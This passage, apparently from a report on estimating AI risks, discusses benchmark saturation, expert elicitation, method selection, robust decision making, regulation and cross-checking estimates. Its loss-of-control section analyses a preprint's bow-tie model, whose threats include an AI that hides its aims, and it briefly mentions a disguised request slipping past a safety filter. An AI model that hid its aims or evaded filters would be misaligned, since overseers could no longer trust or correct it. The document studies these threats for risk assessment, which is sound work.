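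The authors advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can still help with relative judgements, such as which risks to deal with first. That is reasonable for comparing factors within one scenario. Rankings between scenarios are less reliable, because an artefact that turns an increase into a decrease in two of them could also have changed the order of the rest.

### What happened to the benchmarks

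Cybench no longer distinguishes between the best models. In April 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 Cybench tasks, and the model solved every task every time. Anthropic said the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models.

The BountyBench results are less clear. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detected 44 of 46 BountyBench vulnerabilities (96%). This is not comparable with the earlier 12.5%, which came from a general coding agent with up to three attempts at each task, because Antiproof is a purpose-built scanner whose detectors learn from public reports of past flaws.

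Saturation is now clearly the more relevant of the SaferAI team's two cases, because AI has saturated Cybench and, with a specialised system, come close on BountyBench. But the estimates also assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the best AI. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's ability to find and fix software flaws, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A cautious analyst could multiply the estimates by the probability that attackers get access. The SaferAI team left this factor out because determined users could still get around most safeguards. Restricted release may not keep the probability low for long, since Lbath and colleagues also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about as autonomous as earlier leading systems at finding and confirming flaws.

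Saturation causes a deeper problem for the method, because the network has no setting above the hardest task. It therefore produces the same estimate for an AI that only just manages every task and for one that is far more capable. If more capable AI never reduces the damage, the saturation estimate is a minimum, and it does not rise as AI improves further. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but that this was hard to see from benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum and became clear only on newer tests.

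The team can replace its benchmarks, but it would then have to ask the experts for every estimate again. One scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000 with human experts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models substantially exceeded that trend. Even at the estimated rate, task length grows by about 30% in eight weeks.

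SaferAI plans to add cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an AI to attack. These are more realistic than puzzles, but AI models will soon saturate them too. In April, outside testers reported that Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though it failed on a simulation of industrial equipment. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version has since completed all of AISI's simulations. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that tests "intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". Anyone using a method that depends on unsaturated benchmarks must therefore plan to replace them every few months, or use indicators with no upper limit.

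### Missing attacks and fixed defences

The nine scenarios cover only part of cybercrime, so adding up their estimates does not give a total. Murray and colleagues often had to narrow a scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, and they say that full coverage would need many more models. They also preferred attacks with a long history, which excludes any that only AI makes possible. They regard those as unknown unknowns that need a different approach.

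The models also hold defences fixed while attackers improve. The team did this because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and it says that the models could include better defences later. Evidence from 2026 makes the assumption look doubtful. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of publicly disclosed software flaws more than doubled that year, while the time between disclosure and attack did not noticeably change. People who find flaws disclose them largely to get them fixed, so much of AI's new skill seems to have gone into defence. However, disclosure records do not include dollar losses, so they cannot confirm or refute the damage estimates.

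The team has not yet tested its models against real losses. Murray and colleagues point out in the companion paper on method that a number makes such a test possible, because if a model predicts a tenfold rise and yearly damage stays flat, somebody can look for the error. The test would be difficult in practice. The small-company scenario accounts for about $20 million of ransom a year, so a tenfold rise would add $180 million, or 22% of the 2024 ransom total. That total had fallen by about 36% in one year, so ordinary swings could hide the whole effect.

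### Asking for the total directly

In an online discussion of the work, another AI safety researcher questioned whether splitting up the risk improves the answer, and suggested instead describing the AI model in detail to cybersecurity experts and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. The researcher argued that these experts would account for effects the network omits. If an attack became very profitable, more criminals would try it, victims would spend more on defence, and the easiest targets would run out.

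A member of the team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that older research on elicitation favours splitting broad questions into narrower ones. Experts answering a broad question may each picture a different attack. The team also wants to know where the risk comes from, which a single total would not show. The team conceded that fixed behaviour is probably the models' biggest weakness. Copulas could link the number of attacks to their profitability, but the team was not sure that the benefit would outweigh the harm from poorly estimated links.

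The critic still objected that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and that the network obscures this disagreement by using a structure the organisers chose. This seems right about the total, and the team partly accepted it, saying it did not know whether the gain from asking narrow questions remains once the answers are combined. Splitting the estimate into steps is easier to defend as a way to find out which step to protect. The team says it would like to ask for totals as well and use them to calibrate the detailed models, but so far it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

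## Choosing methods by data, type of risk and decision

SaferAI's team spent eight weeks and $10,000 on one ransomware scenario. A company with forty risks on its list cannot do that for each one, and for some risks a full simulation would add little to what the experts already believed. Several published guides help assessors choose a method, but they disagree about when an assessor should give a number.

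### Six questions, in order

An assessor can settle most of the choice by asking six questions:

1. What decision will the result serve? If nobody would act differently, there is no need for an assessment.
2. Can the assessor list the main outcomes? If not, scenarios and STPA come first, and any total has to wait.
3. Is there a record of similar events, and of how many chances they had to happen? If so, the estimate starts from that base rate.
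4. Can somebody test parts of the path to harm? If so, the tests should replace guesses for those parts.
5. Have the experts had feedback on similar judgements? If so, their probabilities deserve some weight. If not, their reasons and disagreements are worth more than their average.
6. Would a finer estimate change the decision? If not, the assessor can stop.

The international standard IEC 31010, *Risk management* (2019), also begins with the decision. The assessor first establishes who will decide, when, and whether they need the risk expressed in words, bands or probabilities. The standard then lists ten factors for choosing a technique, including the time available, legal requirements and the importance of the decision, but does not rank them.

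The middle questions are about evidence, for which Paté-Cornell names five sources: records of the system itself, records of similar systems, tests, models of how the system works, and experts. Records should include near misses. Several near misses preceded the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, but the crew carried on, hoping that a disaster would not happen on their watch. In the payments example, the agent obeys about four forged invoices a year and the reviewer catches three of them, so a company that logs only the money it loses fails to record three-quarters of its evidence about the agent.

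Experts need feedback on their past judgements, as well as knowledge, to give useful numerical estimates. Fraud investigators get this feedback because they find out how most cases end. Nobody has ever found out whether their estimate of the risk of an AI takeover was right, so long experience in AI research does not make someone good at estimating that risk.

The last question can save the most work. Suppose the company changes suppliers' bank details 60 times a year, and a compulsory telephone call to the supplier takes ten minutes. That is ten hours of work, or about $500. If the calls prevented nearly all $1 million bank-details frauds, they would pay for themselves at any yearly probability above

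$$\frac{\$500}{\$1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05\%.$$

The analyst's range for this fraud was 0.1% to 5%, all of it above the break-even point, so the company can require the calls without refining the estimate. A $20,000 software system that did the same job would break even at 2%, well inside the range, so in that case a better estimate would be worth paying for.

### How detailed the answer should be

In *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis* (1996), Paté-Cornell described six levels of detail, numbered 0 to 5. The payments company could answer at any of them.

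| Level | What the analyst provides | The payments example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A named hazard | Forged invoices could make the agent pay out money |
| 1 | The worst case | The company loses everything in the account, say $5 million |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A bank-details fraud costs $1 million |
| 3 | A best estimate | Forged invoices cost $154,000 in an average year |
| 4 | One risk curve | In 5% of years they cost more than $660,000 |
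| 5 | A family of risk curves | The chance of a payout over $500,000 is between 3% and 12%, depending on the reviewer |

Higher levels take more work and are not always better. Level 0 was enough for the telephone calls. Level 1 would be enough if the company could comfortably survive losing the whole account. A risk-averse company needs at least level 4, because an average does not show how bad the bad years could be. Level 5 is useful mainly to someone who could still get more information.

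Level 1 does not work well for general-purpose AI. Someone can always describe a path from a powerful model to human extinction, so every such model has the same worst case, and comparing worst cases does not help in choosing between them. Level 2 avoids this only by having someone decide what is "plausible", which is a judgement about probability even if nobody writes down a number.

### Where the guides disagree

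According to IEC 31010, the choice between qualitative and quantitative methods depends mainly on what form of result people can use and how good the data are. The standard includes indicative ratings of what each technique requires.

| Technique | Starting data | Expertise | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | None | Moderate | Medium |
| Scenario analysis | Low to medium | Moderate | Low to medium |
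| Event tree | Low to medium | Moderate | Medium |
| Risk matrix | Medium | Low to use, moderate to develop | Low |
| Bayesian analysis | Medium | High | Medium |
| Monte Carlo simulation | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Fault tree with probabilities | High | Depends on complexity | Medium to high |

A risk matrix and a Monte Carlo simulation are rated as needing the same amount of data, though the matrix takes less skill and effort. Assessors often fall back on a matrix because they lack data, but they still need to know something useful about a risk's likelihood to place it on the matrix.

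The standard also rates Delphi as strongly applicable to identifying risks but not applicable to estimating their likelihood. AI assessors use Delphi and a related method, IDEA, to estimate likelihood. This is defensible because they often have no other source of probabilities, but it falls outside the role the standard gives Delphi.

The techniques in IEC 31010 work best when a situation is moderately complex and some information exists. For very novel problems with little past experience to draw on, conventional analysis "might not be useful or meaningful", and assessors may have to use several techniques to get a partial understanding. Much of the concern about advanced AI is about such problems.

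The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on food risks, gives firmer advice in its 2018 guidance on uncertainty. Its scientists should look for every source of uncertainty in an assessment and express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability or a range of probabilities. They should describe the rest in words and make clear that the probability holds only if those other matters turn out as assumed. Paté-Cornell also favours numbers. Where statistics are missing, she recommends Bayesian probability, which can include expert judgement. She argues that words do not let people compare risks consistently and usually hide the dependencies between events.

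Stirling, who has studied and served on scientific advisory committees, argued nearly the opposite in *Nature* in 2010. He sorts problems by whether people know the probabilities and whether they know the possible outcomes. If they know both, he calls the problem risk, and the usual calculations work. If they know only the outcomes, he calls it uncertainty and recommends scenarios, sensitivity tests and separate optimistic and pessimistic readings. Ambiguity means people disagree about what the options are or what counts as harm. Ignorance means they know neither the probabilities nor the outcomes, and he recommends keeping choices reversible and pursuing several approaches at once.

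Stirling's best evidence comes from energy. He compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of generating power. Many gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, yet results differed across the studies by many orders of magnitude. The ranges for different technologies overlapped so much that a politician could have found support for almost any ranking of them. Energy is a mature field with far more data than AI risk, so a narrow range in a single AI risk study should not inspire much confidence.

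But this is an argument against a single definitive number, not really against probabilities. Stirling approves of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, which publishes the different rates its members recommend and their reasons. An AI assessor could do the same by publishing each expert's probability and the assumptions behind it. That would also satisfy much of the European guidance. The two approaches still differ when experts cannot agree on what to estimate, because a range of probabilities is no help if each applies to a different event.

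### Matching the method to the kind of risk

| Type of risk | Evidence available | Suitable mix | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, measurable failures | Logs, near misses, repeated tests | Base rates, Bayesian updating, simulation of yearly losses | Ratings, which throw away data |
| AI-assisted crime | Records of earlier crime, tests of AI skill | Baseline from records, expert estimates of uplift at each step, simulation | Treating a benchmark score as the risk |
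| Biological attack | Very few past attacks, trials of single steps, expert surveys | Attack split into steps, controlled trials, wide expert ranges, an upper bound | Projecting from past attacks |
| Accidents among interacting systems | Logs, near misses, mock deployments | STPA, then simulation of the interactions | Multiplying failure rates as if they were independent |
| Loss of control | Tests for warning signs, contested opinion | Scenarios, tests of each safeguard, experts' views kept separate, robust decision making | One pooled probability with a narrow range |
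| Gradual social harm | Surveys, long-term studies, figures on use | Monitoring of trends, comparison groups, consultation with those affected | Event trees, which need a first event |

The payments agent belongs in the top row, at least for ordinary forged invoices. The bank-details fraud is closer to the second row, because the company has no records of its own on that kind of fraud and has to reason from other people's records.

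AI-assisted crime is becoming harder to assess. Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline without AI to become unobtainable as AI spreads into everyone's work. The usual databases of software flaws do not record whether AI helped, even when another source confirms that it did. Comparing volunteers who have AI with volunteers who don't may soon be the only way to measure uplift. Good records from before about 2023 are therefore worth keeping.

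The record of biological attacks is too short to be reassuring. If there had been no mass-casualty attack in 50 years, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at $3/50$, or 6%, which is too high to accept for such an event. Those years also came before capable AI. Splitting the attack into steps helps because researchers can safely test some of them in a controlled trial. But Jackson and colleagues note that biology has no equivalent of the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, so two teams may choose different steps and get results that can't be compared.

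Assessing accidents among interacting systems requires a method that can represent how problems combine. Paté-Cornell describes three storms that converged off the coast of Maine and did far more damage together than they would have done one after another. Agent-based modelling, which simulates many independent actors responding to each other, can produce such combinations without the analyst listing them in advance. Touzet and colleagues outline a case to analyse with STPA, in which a disguised request for a laboratory protocol gets past an AI company's automatic filter and the human who could overrule the filter responds too late. Separate failure rates for the filter and the human would not show the importance of the delay.

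When social harm is gradual, there may be no event to analyse. IEC 31010 acknowledges that consequences can build up unnoticed, so an assessor cannot always describe a risk as a table of events and likelihoods. People also disagree about which outcomes are harmful. Talking to a chatbot every evening may make a teenager more or less lonely, and the teenager, the parents and the company may not agree on what to measure.

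Stirling designed multicriteria mapping for such disputes. Each participant chooses their own criteria, weights them and scores the options on them, and the analyst reports how the ranking differs between participants. Stirling and colleagues tried it on genetically modified crops in 1999, with funding from Unilever. British civil servants told them the results would be "absolutely no use" for making policy, but when the researchers finally reached the minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, she was pleased to have the different views laid out. One minister's reaction proves little, but it suggests that officials may underestimate how much disagreement their superiors can handle.

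### Simulating loss of control

A preprint from June 2026 applied nearly every quantitative tool in this field to the hardest row of the table. It put the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%. The model is a bow-tie with six threats on the left, such as an AI that improves itself or one that hides its aims. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers, each with its own probability of failing. For the AI that hides its aims,

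$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%.$$

The researchers gave every input a low, a best and a high value, drew from these ranges 1,000 times and added up the results for the six threats. The inputs came from surveys, books, reports and online discussions. According to the appendix, the researchers inferred the figures for many barriers because no source stated them.

Multiplying and adding the best guesses by hand gives 12.4%. The simulation changed this central answer by less than half a percentage point, so it mainly contributed the range, which is much too narrow. The simulation varies every input independently, so high and low draws mostly cancel out. But people who read the same books and answer the same surveys are likely to be wrong in the same direction. The total would be about 4% if every input were at its low value and about 30% if every input were at its high value.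 Even in the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, moving just the six starting probabilities together shifts the answer from 8.2% to 17.9%. The researchers nonetheless take the narrow range as a sign of robustness.

They also find it encouraging that the result agrees with expert estimates. But this agreement was to be expected, because many of the same experts supplied the inputs.

Another result is a mistake. The preprint gives the expected severity if control is lost as 1.85 on a ten-point scale, but its formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing by that chance gives a severity of about 14. The total can exceed 10 because the model adds up six consequences that could all happen. The preprint's reassuring conclusion that safeguards would catch about three-quarters of the harm depends on this mistake.

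A simulation of opinions can still be useful for finding out which opinions matter. The preprint reports that better alignment techniques would reduce the risk by about 10.5%, more than any other group of barriers it tested. It did not test limits on computing power as a group, although these also appear in three of the six threats. With the preprint's inputs, they would reduce the risk by about 11.5%. The ranking depends partly on how many times the modellers drew each barrier on the diagram, and anyone who disagrees can point to the exact place. This makes the estimate clearer than an expert's unexplained "about 13%", but it doesn't add evidence.

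In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) judged seven methods on effort, transparency, credibility and other criteria, and recommended combining them. The methods ranged from asking people for their estimates to using Bayesian networks and computer-generated possible worlds. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed the methods that people had used to quantify existential hazards. They also found no single best method, and complained that researchers keep quoting badly made estimates when better ones exist.

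Baum's reply the same year added that methods that are easier to use tend to give worse results, so good estimates cost money, and that people can often make a decision without knowing the probability. The preprint, for example, argues for stronger safeguards because 12.8% is far above the one-in-a-million level that some American and Canadian agencies treat as negligible. That argument would be the same at 4% or 30%, so the researchers could have made it without running the simulation.

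### Limits, rankings and unknowns

Jackson and colleagues report that their workshop moved towards using several models instead of one, partly because different decisions require different things from a model.

Checking a risk against a limit requires an absolute estimate that is accurate, or at least errs on the high side. Suppose the payments company's directors will accept at most a 10% chance of a payout over $500,000 in a year. The chance is 6% with 200 forged invoices a year and 17% with 600, so an error in the number of forgeries can reverse the conclusion. Models built from selected scenarios make this worse because they leave out all other scenarios. Jackson and colleagues describe many current methods as giving, in effect, a lower bound. Such an estimate is good evidence of a problem if it is above the limit, but only weak evidence of safety if it is below.

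Ranking safeguards is easier. A second reviewer who stops 70% of wrongful payouts is better value than software that stops 50% at the same price, whether 200 forgeries arrive or 600. The model must correctly represent how each safeguard works and which attacks it affects, but an error that triples every loss estimate does not change the ranking.

A model for finding unknown risks should be broad. Estimating probabilities can get in the way, because a team that spends a month filling in tables for the variables it has already identified is not looking for new ones. Wisakanto and colleagues' approach, in which assessors examine one feature of a system at a time, suits this purpose better. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors trace paths both forward from the system and backward from the harm. The useful result is a list of things to test next.

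Some limits can be set without estimating a probability. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements for events that nobody will accept. A fixed requirement might be that no single failure can cause a death, which an engineer can check against the design. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for an AI model's behaviour, because nobody can read its design in that way, but they can give them for some parts of the system around it. The payments company cannot prove that its agent will never obey a forgery, but it can have the bank refuse any transfer above $50,000.

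### Deciding without agreed probabilities

In deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for such cases. Analysts start with the options instead of agreeing on a forecast and choosing the best option for it. They test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it does badly, and then improve it or plan when to switch to something else.

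The payments company's experts disagree about how quickly forgers will get strong AI tools. The company could leave things as they are, hire a second reviewer for $40,000 a year, which would stop 70% of losses, or give the agent's work back to clerks for $150,000, which would stop 90%. The table uses the failure rates from the Bayesian network and shows each option's yearly cost, including expected losses. Regret is how much more an option costs than the best option in the same future.

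| Option | All forgers have weak tools | All have strong tools | Strong tools, twice as many forgeries | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | $12,000 | $444,000 | $887,000 | $648,000 |
| Second reviewer | $44,000 | $173,000 | $306,000 | $67,000 |
| Clerks | $151,000 | $194,000 | $239,000 | $139,000 |

Each option is best in one of the futures. A company that wants to limit the worst possible bill would choose the clerks, and one that wants to limit its regret would choose the second reviewer. Stirling mentions both rules as ways for experts to give advice when they can't measure the probabilities.

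Working out what someone would have to believe to choose each option is more useful. At the present number of forgeries, the second reviewer is worth the money if more than about 10% of forgers have strong tools. The clerks are a better choice than the reviewer only if expected losses without either would exceed $550,000 a year. That would take about a quarter more forgeries than now if all the forgers had strong tools, or twice as many if about 60% of them did. The experts may never agree on a forecast, but they might well agree that more than 10% of forgers have strong tools. If they do, the company could hire the reviewer now, count the forgeries each month, and bring back the clerks if the number rises.

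This still depends partly on probability, because somebody has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the analyst adds a future with ten times as many forgeries, the second reviewer's largest regret rises to about $777,000 and the rule favours the clerks instead. The problem is extreme with AI, because once human extinction is on the list, the rule will favour whichever option prevents it, however remote the danger and whatever the cost. Robust decision making works well for choosing among safeguards that are acceptable to most people. It is less helpful for deciding whether to stop building a technology, because people then disagree mostly about which futures to take seriously.

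### What the rules require

IEC 31010 lists legal requirements among the factors in choosing a method, but for AI they narrow the choice very little. Developers of the most advanced models who sign the EU's Code of Practice commit under Measure 3.3 to modelling systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. The Code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what they are. Signatories must also estimate the risks, but may do so in words, bands or probabilities.

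California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability and prescribes no method. A developer that calls its risk "low" and one that publishes a full set of risk curves could both comply. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to have safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

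NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations following it state why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. This is close to asking what decision the assessment will serve. The framework lets each organisation choose what to measure and how much risk to accept. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that most standards written specifically for AI risk date from before general-purpose models, when a developer could still list what a system was for.

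Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the method open while experts disagree about it, since a law that had required a particular benchmark in 2025 would already be out of date. But regulators then cannot compare two developers' reports. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should have to build scenario-based models, that independent experts should audit them, and that regulators should compare the results with a level of risk fixed in advance. Somebody with the authority to set that level would first have to decide what yearly chance of 50 deaths is acceptable.

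## Checking a result with a different method

A regulator who compares a developer's estimate with a fixed level of risk needs a reason to believe the estimate. When the harm is rare, assessors can't wait for enough accidents to test it, so they make a second estimate of the same quantity and compare the two. The comparison is useful only if the second estimate could be right when the first is wrong.

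An estimate can be wrong in its arithmetic, its inputs or its structure, and a check that catches one kind of error can miss the other two. Arithmetic errors include mistakes in a formula and too few simulation runs. The inputs are the numbers the model uses, such as the 200 forged invoices a year in the payments example. The structure is the set of steps and dependencies in the model, and it is wrong if it leaves out a route that forgers could take to the money.

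### Three calculations from the same inputs

Many companies estimate their cyber risk with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a model that combines the frequency and size of losses. Its spreadsheet tool saves time by looking up stored simulation results. The tool accepts only triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then fall in a straight line to the highest. In *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Wang, Neil and Fenton rebuilt the model as a Bayesian network and compared both versions with a plain Monte Carlo simulation of a million runs.

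With triangular inputs the three agreed closely. In one test a company suffers between 20 and 180 losses a year, most likely 80, and each costs between 100 and 200, most likely 175. The average yearly loss was 14,946 from the spreadsheet, 14,730 from the network and 14,778 from the simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the average of its three values, so anyone can check this by hand:

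$$\frac{20+80+180}{3} \times \frac{100+175+200}{3} \approx 14{,}778.$$

The agreement broke down when a few years could bring an extreme number of losses. In one such test all three methods still put the average near 14,000. But the loss exceeded in 1% of years was 29,705 according to the spreadsheet, 43,254 according to the network and 42,892 according to the simulation. Someone who compared only the averages would have missed an error of about 30% in the figure an insurer cares about most. (Two of the three authors also work for Agena, whose commercial software ran the network, but the simulation ran on different software and supports the result.)

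The comparison tests only the arithmetic. All three methods started from the same assumed 20 to 180 losses a year. If the true numbers were a tenth of that, all three answers would be ten times too high but would still agree. All three also follow FAIR's structure, so they would leave out the same things.

### When agreement counts

Suppose two methods estimate the same quantity, their errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ both have variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average has variance

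$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma^2}{4} = \frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

Averaging in a second method's result halves the variance if the errors are independent, but removes only a tenth of it if their correlation $\rho$ is 0.8. Adding more methods hardly helps at that correlation, because the variance with $n$ methods is $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$, which never falls below $\rho\sigma^2$. A hundred methods give about the same variance as 1.25 independent ones. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the methods share.

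Methods with correlated errors also agree more often. If two estimates each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the difference between them has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, so at $\rho = 0.8$ the typical gap is less than half what it would be for independent methods. Very close agreement can therefore be a sign that methods share their mistakes, as when five simulated experts all run on one language model.

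Nobody can measure $\rho$ for two models of AI risk, but an analyst can list the data, experts, scenarios, steps and even modellers that the two share. In the payments example, the event tree gave 1.0 wrongful payout a year and the Bayesian network gave 1.48. Both start from the same number of forged invoices and the same average failure rates for the filter, the agent and the reviewer. Because these inputs were the same in both models, the rough agreement between the results is no evidence that the inputs are correct.

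The ecologist Richard Levins pointed out in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that every model of an ecosystem makes false simplifications. He proposed building several models with different simplifications and trusting the results they share, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea in 1981 to measurements and experiments. He called a result robust if several independent methods lead to it, and warned that the methods are often less independent than they seem.

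Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models guarantees a true result only if one of the models is true. If all of them are false, the shared result may come from a shared mistake, and comparing the models with each other adds no facts about the world. Levins replied that the comparison separates results that depend on the models' common core from results that depend on their simplifications. This more modest claim seems defensible. If an estimate barely changes when the analyst replaces a triangular distribution with a lognormal one, that choice has little effect on the estimate, but the common inputs still need evidence of their own. Jackson and colleagues are right that confidence should rise when models built on different assumptions converge, but only confidence that the result does not depend on the assumptions that differ.

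### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

From 1998 to 2001, an EU project called ASSURANCE had seven teams assess the same ammonia storage plant. The teams included the British safety regulator, the classification society Det Norske Veritas and the Dutch research organisation TNO. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that all the teams had the same documents, site visit and answers to their questions, and that they agreed on a list of accidents to analyse. Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen.

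| Accident | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-inch pipe breaks | Once in 17,000 years | Once in 1,400 years | 12 |
| A pressurised tank ruptures | Once in 2 million years | Once in 77,000 years | 26 |
| A ten-inch pipe ruptures | Once in 50 million years | Once in 2,500 years | 20,000 |
| The arm that unloads trucks fails | Once in 6.7 million years | Once in 270 years | 25,000 |

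Most of this came from the teams' assumptions about the equipment, not from disagreement about how often metal fails. For the ten-inch pipe, one team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year. Another assumed 800 metres in constant use and got a figure 3,500 times as high, although their failure rates per metre differed by only about 12%. Two other teams took the failure rate of the refrigerated tank from the same source, but their results differed by a factor of 50, apparently because they classified its outer wall differently. Lauridsen and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty operational, because it comes from analysts' choices and not from chance or gaps in scientific knowledge.

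One number in the published comparison looks like a mistake. A team put the chance that the ship-unloading arm fails at 6.8 in a million per delivery, with six deliveries a year. That makes about 41 in a million per year, but the table lists 4.1, and the coordinators repeat that figure as the bottom of the range.

Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between teams' results. One team's range is therefore a poor guide to what another competent team would find. AI assessors probably have to expect at least as much disagreement, since they lack the decades of failure records that chemical engineers have.

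The six teams agreed more on the ranking of the accidents than on the numbers. Four of them ranked the ship-unloading arm first, and Lauridsen and colleagues report that all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last (though one team's figure for the ten-inch pipe was lower still). But the seventh team, which counted how many independent safeguards would have to fail, nearly reversed this order, placing the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues answer that a count of safeguards means little without a judgement of how good each one is. That is fair, but the six teams that agreed had all used the same general approach.

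### An outside record that conflicts with the model

The payments company's analyst has a third estimate, of 0.27 payouts a year, from updating the agent's error rate with test results. Now a trade group has collected records from five similar firms that have each used a similar agent for two years. Between them they report one payout in ten company-years, or 0.1 a year. If payouts are independent, the 95% interval runs from the rate at which one or more would be a surprise to the rate at which one or fewer would be:

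$$1 - e^{-10\lambda} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \approx 0.003, \qquad e^{-10\lambda}(1+10\lambda) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \lambda \approx 0.56.$$

| Estimate | Payouts a year | Expected in ten company-years | Chance of one or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree | 1.0 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Bayesian network | 1.48 | 14.8 | 0.0006% |
| Updated with tests | 0.27 | 2.7 | 25% |

The record conflicts with the event tree and the network. It is compatible with 0.27, but it supports that figure only weakly because it is also compatible with almost any rate from zero to one payout every two years.

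The conflict matters because the company can buy a safeguard that costs $60,000 a year and halves its losses. With an average payout of $154,000, the safeguard saves $77,000 a year at a rate of 1.0 payout a year, and $21,000 at a rate of 0.27. It pays for itself above about 0.78 payouts a year.

The record consists of real events, but the analyst should check whether it measures the same thing as the model before trusting it more. The other firms may attract fewer forgers. If each receives 40 forged invoices a year instead of 200, their record translates to 0.5 payouts a year at this company's volume, with an upper limit of 2.8.

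Firms may also fail to notice that they paid out on a convincing forgery, or may notice and prefer not to tell a trade group. If they report only a quarter of their payouts, the true rate is about 0.4, with a range of 0.01 to 2.2. That range includes 1.0, so the conflict disappears. The same is true whenever they report less than about 56% of their payouts.

The ten company-years may not be independent either, since they cover only two calendar years. In one version of the network, all forgers have strong tools in some years and weak tools in others. The chance that they had weak tools in both years is then one in four, and the chance of seeing one payout or none rises from 0.0006% to about 20%.

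Near misses would help most, because there are more of them. The event tree implies that reviewers at the five firms caught about 30 forgeries that the agent had approved. With the error rate updated from the tests, the number is about 8. If the firms logged about 8, the original guess for the agent's error rate was too high. If they logged about 30, the guess was about right, and either the reviewers are better than expected or the firms are overlooking payouts. An auditor could tell which by matching a random sample of paid invoices with purchase orders.

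The analyst should decide how to make each of these adjustments before seeing which way it moves the result. Otherwise, with so many adjustments available, the analyst could easily stop at whichever one supports the original estimate.

### Two estimates of AI-enabled biological risk

Two 2025 studies used different methods to estimate how much AI might raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports direct forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built a model with six parameters, including the number of people with various levels of training, the share who would attempt an attack in a given year, and the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic.

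| | Panel's median expert | Righetti's model |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | An epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, started deliberately by one to five people, in a given year |
| Risk without the AI advance | 0.3% | 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) |
| The AI advance | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps attackers plan |
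| Risk with it | 1.5% | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |

The two estimates cover different events, although the results look similar and in both AI multiplies the risk by between five and seven. The panel's estimate includes attacks by states and large groups, and probably laboratory accidents, which the institute explicitly counted in a later survey. Righetti's covers only individuals and very small groups. His lower death threshold makes little difference, because he expects at least 100,000 deaths in about 95% of the epidemics that take off.

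Righetti's event is therefore nearly a subset of the panel's, so the two baselines are consistent as long as his is smaller. His is smaller, but this is a weak test, because a baseline of 0.001% would also have passed. Together, the baselines imply that lone attackers account for about half of the risk, and accidents, states and organised groups for the other half. Anyone who finds that split implausible has a reason to doubt at least one of the estimates.

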